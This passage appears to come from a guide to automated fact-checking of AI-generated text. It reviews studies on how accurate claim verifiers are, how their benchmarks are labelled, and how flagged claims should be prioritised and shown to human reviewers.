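A programmer can check a claim separately against its cited source and the wider evidence by running the verification instruction twice, first with only the cited source and then with everything the search found.

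A program should also confirm that each quotation appears in the source, because some models alter or invent quotations. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) asked models to support clinical statements with exact quotations. All of Claude Opus 5's quotations passed the check for exact wording, compared with 98.9% of Claude Sonnet 5's and 69.0% of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5's. This check takes little compute, but a genuine quotation can still be irrelevant to the claim, so the verdict needs a separate check.

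## How accurate are automated verifiers, and how is that measured?

Researchers usually score a verifier against human verdicts, assuming that careful specialists seldom make mistakes. *DeepFact* tested this assumption on long research reports written by AI systems, and the specialists did much worse than their confidence suggested.

### Hidden test items for specialists

The researchers recruited PhD students in fields such as public health, education and control theory. Each student wrote research questions about subjects they had published on, and AI systems answered them with long reports. The student chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking and judged about 40 claims from each. The test set has 15 reports, which suggests only about five students took part.

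The 621 claims in the test set included 143 hidden items with known answers. Of these, 23 were accurate, and the other 120 were real sentences into which the researchers had inserted an error. In one, they swapped the two papers the sentence cited. In another, they changed the share of soil bacteria carrying an antibiotic-resistance gene from one in 1,000 to one in 300. The specialists knew about the hidden tests and knew that their full pay depended on passing them.

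Specialists working alone gave the right verdict on 60.8% of the hidden items. Rejecting every item would have scored 83.9%, because that share of the items contained errors. The specialists got 56 items wrong, and only 23 items were accurate, so they must have accepted at least 33 of the planted errors.

### Auditing disputed verdicts

The researchers then stopped treating the specialists' verdicts as final. Their procedure, Audit-then-Score, works as follows:

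1. A verifier judges every claim in the benchmark.
2. Where its verdict differs from the current one, it submits its own verdict with evidence.
3. A specialist compares the two cases and changes the benchmark only if the verifier's case is stronger.
4. The researchers score the verifier against the revised benchmark.

They ran three of these audits, each with a stronger verifier.

| Round | Verifier that challenged the verdicts | Claims that needed a specialist's attention | Accuracy on hidden items |
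|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists alone | – | 621 | 60.8% |
| First audit | SmolAgents (GPT-4.1) | 361 | 80.4% |
| Second audit | DeepFact-Eval (GPT-4.1) | 247 | About 86% |
| Third audit | DeepFact-Eval (GPT-5) | 182 | 90.9% |

The specialists' improvement seems to come from the verifier's evidence. In the first audit, they corrected their verdicts on 22.4% of the hidden items when the verifier was right, and on none when the verifier was also wrong. They didn't simply copy the verifier either. They had been right on 16.1% of the items where the verifier was wrong, and they changed to the wrong verdict on only 2.8%. However, no group of specialists reviewed the same claims again without a verifier, so a second look alone might also have helped.

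The final 90.9% is still seven points above what a verifier would score by rejecting every claim. The hidden test has only 23 accurate items, so it provides little evidence of how often the audited verdicts reject sound claims.

### A large lead with two different causes

DeepFact-Eval, the verifier from the later audits, is slower and more thorough than pipelines such as SAFE, which judge claims from short search snippets. It reads the whole report to work out what a claim refers to, writes up to five searches, and summarizes the documents they return. It then checks each document for details that the summary left out. If the evidence is still insufficient, it can search once more before giving a verdict and a reason. It judges whole sentences and marks a sentence unsupported if any part of it is unsupported.

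With GPT-4.1 it reached 83.4% accuracy, 27.5 points above SAFE and 14.3 above GPT-Researcher, an open-source research agent that the researchers adapted for verification. They didn't publish false acceptance rates, but their accuracy, precision and recall figures imply the approximate rates below.

| Verifier | Accuracy | False acceptance (approximate) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 23% | 63% |
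| SAFE | 55.9% | 20% | 59% |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 41% | 42% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 78% | 1% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 24% | 12% |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 44% | 11% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 20% | 8% |

When both used the same model, SAFE accepted slightly fewer unsound claims than DeepFact-Eval. It was less accurate overall because it rejected more than half of the sound claims, often after failing to find the evidence. GPT-Researcher, by contrast, accepted almost every claim. Approving every claim would have given an accuracy of about 61%, higher than that of SAFE, VeriScore or FIRE.

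Accuracy figures also fail to show most of the harm from checking claims in batches. Checking ten related claims together cut the cost per claim from $1.16 to $0.21. By these estimates, it also nearly doubled the number of bad claims the verifier let through, although the researchers call the loss of accuracy minor.

Error rates can differ widely between benchmarks. SAFE accepted about 20% of the bad claims on this benchmark and roughly 65% in the EAVer tests. One reason may be that SAFE split each sentence into several claims here, and a single failed claim was enough to reject the whole sentence.

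### What the choice of test items contributed

About half of the unsupported claims in the test set are planted errors, and the researchers don't report how the verifiers did on natural errors alone. Because a report can contain hundreds of claims, the researchers chose the remaining claims by favoring important ones and ones that SmolAgents had flagged. This gives extra weight to SmolAgents' false alarms, which probably lowered its score of 68.8%.

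The labels may favor DeepFact-Eval more directly. Specialists revised them in two rounds after reading arguments generated by DeepFact-Eval, but none from SAFE or GPT-Researcher. The audit procedure would normally include challenges from every new verifier, but the researchers skipped this step because no rival had beaten DeepFact-Eval on the hidden items. They acknowledge that repeated audits can tune a benchmark to the reasoning style of the verifiers involved, and they plan periodic expert reviews to correct for this.

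It is unclear how many of the 14.3 points this explains. A resampling test put the lead over GPT-Researcher at between 7 and 23 points, but that range reflects only random variation in which reports were tested. Some of the lead is surely real, because GPT-Researcher accepted so many bad claims that they must include at least a third of the planted errors, and the labels on those errors don't depend on any audit.

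### When the answer key is wrong

The researchers also ran DeepFact-Eval on older benchmarks and examined the cases where it disagreed with the human label. On SciFact, it disagreed on 29 of 188 claims. In 12 of these, the benchmark's own evidence didn't justify its label. For example, one claim labeled true is that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. The supporting study found no convincing link for common variants of the gene, but a rare variant is known to raise the risk.

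Specialists could settle 10 of the other 17 cases, and they agreed with the verifier on 4. After extrapolating from these, the researchers raised their estimate of its accuracy from 84.6% to 94.7%. On ExpertQA, a set of answers that experts had rated, DeepFact-Eval disagreed with 90 of 200 labels. Specialists rechecked 30 of these without seeing either verdict and agreed with the verifier on 28.

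Human labels contain a fair number of errors, so a good verifier can be marked wrong when it is right. But rechecking only the claims where the verifier and the label disagree can only raise the verifier's score, because claims they both get wrong in the same way are never rechecked and still count as successes. A fairer estimate would also recheck a random sample of the claims where they agree.

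### Two verifiers, two error rates

Many studies have no human labels and report the share of claims their verifier flags. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026) shows how much that share can depend on the verifier. The paper audits Reddit Answers, a search feature that writes answers from Reddit users' comments. In one part of the audit, two models judged whether comments supported each of 2,000 claims taken from the answers. The models saw the comments the answer quoted, other comments it listed as sources, and the eight most similar comments that Reddit Answers had retrieved but not used.

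MiniCheck, a model built for this task, found no support for 28.8% of the claims. GPT-4o-mini found none for 11.0%. These are the counts that the published rates imply:

| | GPT-4o-mini flagged | GPT-4o-mini passed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck flagged | 174 (8.7%) | 402 (20.1%) |
| MiniCheck passed | 46 (2.3%) | 1,378 (68.9%) |

The models gave the same verdict on 77.6% of the claims, which sounds reassuring. But they would often agree by chance, because both passed most claims. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

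κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the verdicts were unrelated, both models would flag 0.288 × 0.110 = 3.2% of the claims and both would pass 0.712 × 0.890 = 63.4%, so they would agree on about 66.5%. They actually agreed on 77.6%, so kappa is (0.776 − 0.665) ÷ (1 − 0.665), or 0.33, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Goyal and colleagues report kappa separately for each kind of evidence, with 0.42 for the quoted comments and only 0.09 for the comments that the system had retrieved but not used.

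Kappa measures agreement, so it can't show which model is right. MiniCheck's record on another benchmark doesn't settle it either. Its balanced accuracy there was 77.4%, and several combinations of errors would produce that figure:

| If MiniCheck catches | And wrongly flags | Then 28.8% flagged means |
|---|---|---|
| 77.4% of unsupported claims | 22.6% of supported claims | About 11% are unsupported |
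| 64.8% of unsupported claims | 10% of supported claims | About 34% are unsupported |

Both rows have the same balanced accuracy and share of flagged claims, but the implied rate of unsupported claims differs by a factor of three.

The true error rate could be lower than the 8.7% of claims that both models flagged or higher than the 31.1% that at least one flagged, because two models can make the same mistake. Goyal and colleagues accept neither rate as the true one and place more weight on comparisons between subjects. Each model flagged a larger share of claims in finance than in any other subject, 37.5% for one model and 13.5% for the other. This could mean that financial claims are harder to verify, rather than that the answers about finance are worse.

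### OpenAI's web-using grader

Companies also use automated verifiers to measure how often their own products are wrong. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a grader model with web access looked for factual errors in answers to prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. The share of claims it marked as wrong was 26% lower for GPT-5's fast version than for GPT-4o, and 65% lower for GPT-5's reasoning version than for o3, the previous reasoning model. The share of answers with at least one major error was 44% lower in the first comparison and 78% lower in the second.

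OpenAI had people independently judge claims the grader had extracted, and they agreed with it on 75% of them. Staff then reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find real errors the human raters had missed. This is plausible given how the *DeepFact* specialists did, but this review, too, covered only disagreements. The raters also judged only claims the grader had extracted, so the check can't reveal errors in claims the grader overlooked.

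The 75% agreement is hard to interpret without knowing how many claims each side considered wrong. If both sides considered half of them wrong, kappa would be 0.5. If both considered 10% wrong, they would agree on 82% by chance, so 75% would be worse than chance.

A second test used questions from public benchmarks. One instance of o3 listed the claims in an answer, and other instances checked them in batches of ten with a browsing tool. The reasoning version of GPT-5 made less than a fifth as many errors as o3 by this measure. Because o3 also graded its own answers, it could have repeated some of its mistakes when checking them, which would have made the gap look smaller than it was. OpenAI doesn't report how often this grader agreed with human graders.

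Aigazine, which covers AI news, reports that OpenAI again used a grader with web access for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and that the share of incorrect claims was 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking, 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. If the grader for GPT-5 flagged claims about as rarely, it is unlikely to have disagreed with people on a quarter of randomly chosen claims, unless the people flagged far more than it did. The human check therefore probably used a sample with many flagged claims, in which case the 75% agreement is weak evidence of the grader's accuracy on claims it passed.

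The Verge reports that, according to OpenAI, the later GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on prompts about subjects such as medicine and law. Combining such percentages across releases would be a mistake. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that scores on its safety benchmarks generally aren't comparable with those in earlier cards because the graders and datasets change, and the same caution makes sense for error rates.

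### The same claims with different labels

*Peerify* shows how much scores can change when only the labels change. Its pipeline splits a scientific peer review into claims, retrieves passages from the paper under review, and has a model judge whether they support each claim. The claims come from reviews for the 2024 NeurIPS and ICLR machine-learning conferences, and each has two labels, one based on the discussion with the authors and one based on the paper.

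Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues also made 500 easier claims, all supported, directly from papers, and had people label 300 of the review claims. The table shows accuracy with one of the four retrieval methods, which searches for passages with similar meaning. The last row is the score for always giving the most common label.

| Verifier | Claims made from papers | Labels from the discussion | Labels from the paper | Human labels |
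|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 85.2% | 24.4% | 51.4% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 82.0% | 29.4% | 41.4% | 29.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.8% | 25.6% | 38.6% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.0% | 28.7% | 37.1% | 28.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.2% | 32.4% | 20.9% | 30.7% |
| Most common label | 100% | 38.8% | 44.9% | 35.7% |

When scored against labels from the paper, o4-mini is the best of the five verifiers and Qwen2.5-7B the worst, but the order is reversed with labels from the discussion. The verifiers were given only passages from the paper, so they had no evidence of points an author had conceded in the discussion. Their low scores against the discussion labels may reflect this missing evidence more than their judgment.

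The human labels seem to have the same problem. Their totals closely resemble those of the discussion labels, and the annotators worked on claims from that set. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues call the human-label scores the cleanest estimate of how far verifiers are from mastering the task, but this is true only if someone could reach the human verdicts from the paper alone. The automated labels matched the human ones on 90.3% of the 300 claims, which supports the labels taken from the discussion but doesn't validate those taken from the paper.

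GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed the paper's labels. A person decided only the 43% of cases in which the two models disagreed, so any mistake that both models made stayed in the labels.

The high scores in the first column measure only how rarely verifiers raise false alarms, because every claim in it is supported. A verifier that approved everything would score 100%. The researchers examined 150 of the errors in this column. In 55%, the verifier had the right passage but rejected the claim over a minor detail, such as an exact count that the passage didn't repeat. In another 36%, the search had missed the right passage.

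### What each kind of test can overstate

| Test design | Advantage | What it can overstate |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | The right answer is known | Skill at catching natural errors, if the planted ones are easier to notice |
| Natural errors | They resemble real use | Recall, because errors that the annotators missed don't count |
| Fixed text | Every verifier judges the same claims | Reliability when a model checks its own work |
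| The model's own text | It matches how people use self-checking | The skill of a verifier whose generator makes obvious mistakes |
| Accuracy | It covers both kinds of error | A verifier that passes everything, when errors are rare |
| False acceptance rate | It shows what gets through | A verifier that flags everything |
| Human labels | They don't depend on the verifiers under test | The verifier's error rate, when the labels are wrong |
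| Audited labels | They correct some human mistakes | Verifiers whose arguments shaped the labels |

The *DeepFact* specialists found that planted errors aren't always easy to detect, but Tsui's results suggest that natural errors can be much harder. Song's main trials used planted errors. Self-attribution bias is the main reason to distrust tests that use fixed text.

Someone choosing a verifier would probably learn the most by testing it on text from the system they plan to check. Two people could label the claims without seeing the verifier's verdicts, and a third could review the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements. The results should include the false acceptance rate and the false alarm rate.

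Measuring a verifier's false acceptance rate takes many labeled claims. If a verifier passes 5 of 50 bad claims, its measured rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 21%. If one claim in 20 is bad, finding 50 bad ones means labeling about 1,000 claims. Testers can label fewer by including claims that another verifier has flagged, but they then have to reweight the results to match ordinary text, and the other verifier should not be one of those being compared.

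## How should flagged claims reach a human reviewer?

A verifier saves work only if checking its flags takes less time than checking the whole text. Suppose a text contains 200 claims, of which 10 are wrong, and the verifier misses 40% of the wrong claims and flags 5% of the sound ones. On average, it flags 6 wrong claims and 9.5 sound ones, so about 39% of its flags are correct, and 4 errors remain unflagged. At five minutes per claim, reviewing the flagged claims takes about 80 minutes, while checking all 200 would take nearly 17 hours.

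With the same verifier, the result depends on how many of the claims are wrong:

| Wrong claims in 200 | Flags | Correct flags | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.1 | 11% | 0.8 |
| 10 | 15.5 | 39% | 4 |
| 22 | 22.1 | 60% | 8.8 |
| 40 | 32 | 75% | 16 |

Twenty-two in 200 is about the one-in-nine rate of unsupported claims that Petrova reports for Google's AI summaries.

A stricter verifier misses fewer errors but creates more work. These invented rates show the trade-off for a text with 10 wrong claims:

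| Wrong claims passed | Sound claims flagged | Flags | Errors missed | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1% | 5.9 | 6 | 0.5 hours |
| 40% | 5% | 15.5 | 4 | 1.3 hours |
| 20% | 15% | 36.5 | 2 | 3 hours |
| 10% | 30% | 66 | 1 | 5.5 hours |

Cutting missed errors from 4 to 2 adds 21 flags, and cutting them from 2 to 1 adds almost 30 more. The extra review may be worthwhile for drug doses but not for a travel guide.

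Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, faced a trade-off between catching errors and avoiding false flags when they wrote their verifier's prompt. Without worked examples, the verifier caught 44% of wrong facts, and 95% of its flags were correct. With four examples, it caught 78%, but only 61% of its flags were correct. They chose the prompt that caught more wrong facts.

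### A threshold tested by professional fact-checkers

*Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims* (Arya, Yenne and Kumar, 2026) introduces RealTiCheck, a system that searches the web for news about a claim and uses language models to assess whether the evidence supports it. An adjustable threshold sets what share of the evidence must support the claim. With four relevant articles, for example, a 75% threshold requires three to support the claim, and a 25% threshold requires one.

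On existing benchmarks, RealTiCheck reached a macro-F1 of 0.81. Using only mainstream news improved macro-F1 by 5.9%, using only relevant documents by 14.7%, and doing both by 19.1%. A simple majority vote over the evidence often did worse than a tuned threshold.

The researchers then hired seven professional fact-checkers for six days to judge 174 claims, each less than 24 hours old. At the 75% threshold, RealTiCheck's precision on supported claims was 0.88, so the fact-checkers disagreed with about one in eight of its "supported" verdicts. At the 25% threshold, its F1 on supported claims was 0.83.

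The fact-checkers also disagreed among themselves. On the claims where they were unanimous, RealTiCheck's F1 was 0.87, which suggests that some of its apparent mistakes were on claims that divide professionals. These scores cover only the "supported" label, so they don't measure how many bad claims it would let through. A system that approved every claim would also have an F1 of 0.83 if 71% of the claims were supported.

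### Conformal filtering

Conformal filtering uses labeled examples to choose a threshold that comes with a statistical guarantee. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, applied it as follows:

1. Label every claim in a set of n example answers as supported or not.
2. Give each claim a score. Theirs is high when a retrieved document closely resembles both the question and the claim.
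3. For each example answer, find the lowest threshold that removes all its unsupported claims.
4. Sort these n thresholds and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, counting from the smallest, where α is the tolerated failure rate and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
5. In each new answer, delete every claim that scores below this threshold.

The guarantee is:

Pr(every claim kept in a new answer is supported) ≥ 1 − α

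With α = 0.05, at least 95% of filtered answers should contain no unsupported claim. This guarantee is an average over answers, so it doesn't apply to any particular answer or subject. It also assumes that the labels are right and that the new answers are exchangeable with the examples, which roughly means that they come from the same mix of questions and systems, so a threshold calibrated on history questions isn't guaranteed to work for medical ones.

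Rehman and Yeh tested the method on systems that search up to three times, using earlier results to write the next query. They used 60 questions from each of three benchmarks, with 30 for calibration and 30 for testing, and averaged the results over 100 ways of splitting them. Before filtering, 55.6% to 76.0% of answers were fully supported. With a 95% target, the rate rose to between 95.8% and 97.2%, but the filter deleted most of the content:

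| Model and benchmark | Claims kept | Answers with any claim left | Of those, fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Natural Questions | 4.4% | 9.7% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, HotpotQA | 5.2% | 10.8% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, TriviaQA | 31.1% | 48.4% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 14.9% | 31.9% | 92.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 8.4% | 22.0% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 28.2% | 51.4% | 93.8% |

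An empty answer counts as a success because it contains no unsupported claim. Someone who read only the non-empty answers would therefore find errors more often than the 95% target implies.

The small calibration set helps explain the heavy deletion. With 30 examples, the formula gives ⌈31 × 0.95⌉ = 30, so the filter uses the highest of the 30 thresholds. A single answer with a high-scoring false claim can therefore set the threshold for every answer. Such claims are easy to produce because a sentence with the wrong date can closely resemble a document about the right event.

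The labels are another weak point because the model that wrote the answers also labeled the claims, although it could see the reference answer and the evidence. If it accepted some of its own errors, those errors would count as supported claims under the guarantee.

A review system could send low-scoring claims to a person instead of deleting them. But with these scores and a 95% target, the reviewer would receive 69% to 96% of all claims.

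### Errors that never enter the queue

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) examined both the claims a verifier flagged and those it accepted. GPT-5.4 answered 160 cardiology questions from memory, and GPT-4.1-mini compared each claim with passages from European guidelines. The researchers repeated this three times with four ways of searching the guidelines.

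The verifier marked 606 claims as contradicted. A manual audit, in which a practicing internist confirmed the errors, found that only 284 (47%) were hallucinations. The verifier had misjudged 235 sound claims, and the other 87 followed a different source or guideline version.

The internist also judged 100 accepted claims without seeing any verdicts. A second model had agreed with the verifier on 89 of them, and 2 of these were wrong. It had disputed the other 11, and 3 of these were wrong. In the larger sample of 300 accepted claims, the second model disputed only 11, so the estimated error rate has to give those claims less weight:

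(289/300 × 2/89) + (11/300 × 3/11) = 3.2%

An estimated 452 of the 14,274 claims the pipeline accepted would be wrong, more than the 284 errors the verifier caught. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from 95 to 963, because it is based on five errors and one expert's judgment.

Masimov and colleagues conclude that the pipeline reduced hallucinated content about tenfold, from 284 flagged errors to 32 final answers with a genuine error. That comparison mixes claims with answers and leaves out errors that the verifier accepted. A reviewer who sees only flagged claims can also miss those errors by assuming that everything else is right.

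A reviewer can check a random sample of confirmed claims for errors the verifier missed. In the 200-claim example, about 184 claims pass and 4 of them are wrong, so a sample of 30 has only an even chance of including an error. Sampling is more useful for estimating the error rate across many texts. If a reviewer checks 300 randomly chosen confirmed claims and finds no errors, the true rate is probably below about 1% (3 ÷ 300, a standard approximation for a 95% upper limit).

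### Which flags should come first?

A reviewer with limited time should start with the claims that are likely to do the most damage. A simple priority score multiplies the chance that a claim is wrong by the harm it would cause, here on a scale from 1 to 10:

| Claim | Verdict | Chance it is wrong | Harm | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The maximum daily dose is 40 mg | Contradicted | 60% | 10 | 6 |
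| The drug is safe during pregnancy | Unsupported | 20% | 10 | 2 |
| The manufacturer was founded in 1921 | Contradicted | 60% | 1 | 0.6 |

These numbers are invented, but they show why the verdict alone shouldn't determine the order, since the unsupported safety claim comes before the contradicted founding date. The chances should come from earlier reviews of the same verifier's flags, and someone who knows the subject should decide in advance which kinds of claim are dangerous.

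Agreement between checks can refine the order in which flagged claims are reviewed. In the cardiology audit, 56% of the distinct claims flagged under all four search methods were hallucinations, compared with 26% of those flagged under only one. Claims that one model confirms but another disputes also belong in the queue, since 27% of those the internist checked were wrong.

### Should a program correct the flags itself?

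Some pipelines rewrite flagged claims without waiting for a person. Vladika and colleagues' system splits a medical answer into facts, retrieves seven guideline passages for each fact, and labels the fact true or false. It then rewrites the false facts and updates the answer. Medical experts evaluated the results for 215 questions, including 40 based on real patients whose cases a hospital's tumor board had discussed. All the results below are for GPT-4o.

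| Measure | Prostate cancer, used for tuning | Prostate and breast cancer | Tumor board | Neurology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 50 | 60 | 40 | 65 |
| Wrong facts flagged | 78% | 47% | 46% | 52% |
| Correct flags | 66% | 100% | 85% | 86% |
| Hallucinations flagged | 50% | 38% | 25% | 0% |
| Answers improved | 20% | 10% | 50% | 7.7% |
| Answers made worse | 8% | 0% | 7.5% | 3% |

In every set, more answers improved than got worse, but the system missed about half the wrong facts outside the tuning set. The abstract's 80% hallucination detection rate comes from another model, MedGemma 27B, on the tuning set. The detection rates for GPT-4o are imprecise because hallucinations made up at most about 2% of the roughly 400 to 500 facts in each set.

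Claim checking wasn't always the best way to improve an answer. On an automated test of guideline adherence, GPT-4o's score rose from 25.4 to 26.5 with claim checking and to 28.3 when it criticized and revised its own answer. A small Llama model gained much more from claim checking. GPT-4o also graded the test, so its own gains may be less reliable.

Automatic correction can also turn a false alarm into a real error. When Llama 3 70B wrongly flagged a fact in the tuning set, its rewrite made the fact false half the time, although there were few such cases. In the cardiology study, the verifier wrongly flagged 75 distinct claims, and rewriting turned 15 of them into errors. Corrections introduced 17 of the 49 genuine errors that the verifier still flagged in the final answers. When errors could cause serious harm, a person should therefore see the flag before the text changes.

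### Do explanations make people more accurate?

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check 15 AI-generated answers about three science articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full articles, another had three relevant paragraphs per answer, and a third had only an AI explanation, described in the instructions as a check by a different AI. The values in the last column are approximate, calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates.

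| What people saw | Time per correct judgment | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% | 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% | 19% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% | 60% |

Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly, but people with the AI explanation were much worse at spotting wrong answers. They made up for it by accepting nearly all the right ones. They also reported more trust in the AI that had produced the answers, though not in the explanations themselves.

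The experiment probably overstates the danger of an honest verifier's explanations. The prompt told the model to justify every answer, even the wrong ones, although it sometimes objected. The participants were members of the public with little at stake, and those shown explanations couldn't open the article.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people eight claims, each with an AI verdict, a certainty score and two evidence documents they could open. Some participants also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. Participants had to choose between using the verdict and doing more research.

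Participants used 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. But 83% of those without an explanation opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one. Everyone saw an AI verdict, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better without one.

The studies differ in many ways, but together they suggest that an explanation does less harm when readers can open the source with one click. The benefits and risks can also occur together, as *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports among doctors. Vladika and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which clinicians trusted AI recommendations more when the system split them into claims linked to guidelines, but greater trust helps only if the recommendations are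 sound.

### What the reviewer should see

For the false claim about Marie Curie's prize, an entry in the queue could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1910 |
| Original sentence | "She won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1910, and she kept a cat named Radium." |
| Quotation | "Nobel Prize in Chemistry 1911" |
| Link | The passage on the Nobel Prize website |
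| Verdict | Contradicted |
| Reason | The source gives 1911 and lists no other chemistry prize |

The original sentence lets the reviewer notice a claim that the pipeline split badly. The verifier's list of places searched for an unsupported claim saves the reviewer from repeating the search.

A reviewer may need more than one quotation to check a flagged claim. When Vladika and colleagues had GPT-4o trace facts to guideline passages, its first choice was right 75% of the time, but its top three included the right passage 91.9% of the time. Showing reviewers three passages would therefore help. For claims that summarize a lot of material, a link to the full document would also help, because Irons and colleagues' participants were more accurate on lists and summaries with the full article than with the AI explanation.

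This entry puts the quotation before the verdict so that the reviewer can form an opinion first. For the most harmful claims, the software could hide the verdict and reason until the reviewer has decided. Warren and colleagues describe this approach, known as cognitive forcing, as a way to reduce overreliance, but didn't test it. Hiding the verifier's case permanently would probably be a mistake, since the specialists in *DeepFact* became more accurate when they audited a verifier's evidence.

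### Is manual fact-checking over?

*Manual fact-checking is over* (Caulfield, 2026) argues that AI should do the first check and people should supervise it. Caulfield had an AI agent investigate 82 photos from X overnight and was impressed by the results. One photo supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez buying a video game as children in 2004. The agent noticed Xbox copies of the game on the shelf and found that the Xbox version hadn't come out until June 2005.

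Caulfield predicts that by mid-2027 every fact-checker will supervise a largely automated process. The post makes a good case that agents can find evidence a person would miss, but it gives no error rate. Caulfield also says the work still "requires human validation". An independent reviewer would need to check all 82 reports, including the convincing ones, to show how much supervision the agents need.

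Tests of ordinary chatbots have had mixed results. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organization, found that several models repeated misinformation about fake content, even after it had published corrections. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that in a test by NPR and NewsGuard, chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and did better than search engines. Neither result is strong evidence about how an agent built for fact-checking would perform.

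Woollacott (2026) reports in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* that businesses already use one AI to check another. In the survey Woollacott describes, 56% of British business leaders had made a major decision based on AI output that later proved wrong or misleading. This shows that many errors get past the people in charge, though not that a second AI had approved the output.

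Ordinary software can do some of the work of both the AI and the reviewer. It can test whether a link opens, a quotation appears in the source, or a date falls within a range, and it gives the same result every time. Masimov and colleagues estimate that comparing numbers and the wording of recommendations would have caught four of the five errors in their sample of accepted claims. The software still needs the right passage to compare against, and a mismatch can be a false alarm, as it was for most of the band gaps in Polat and colleagues' database check.

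Software rules can help check photos like Caulfield's, but not every claim that comes with them. The agent couldn't read SynthID, an invisible watermark in images from some AI tools, so it had to look for clues such as the Xbox games. Caulfield added watermark checks to a couple of the reports in about thirty seconds. One check showed that AI had made or edited a picture of John F. Kennedy having a back brace fastened. Kennedy did wear a brace, though, and a watermark can't settle the medical dispute over the post's further claim that the brace caused his death.
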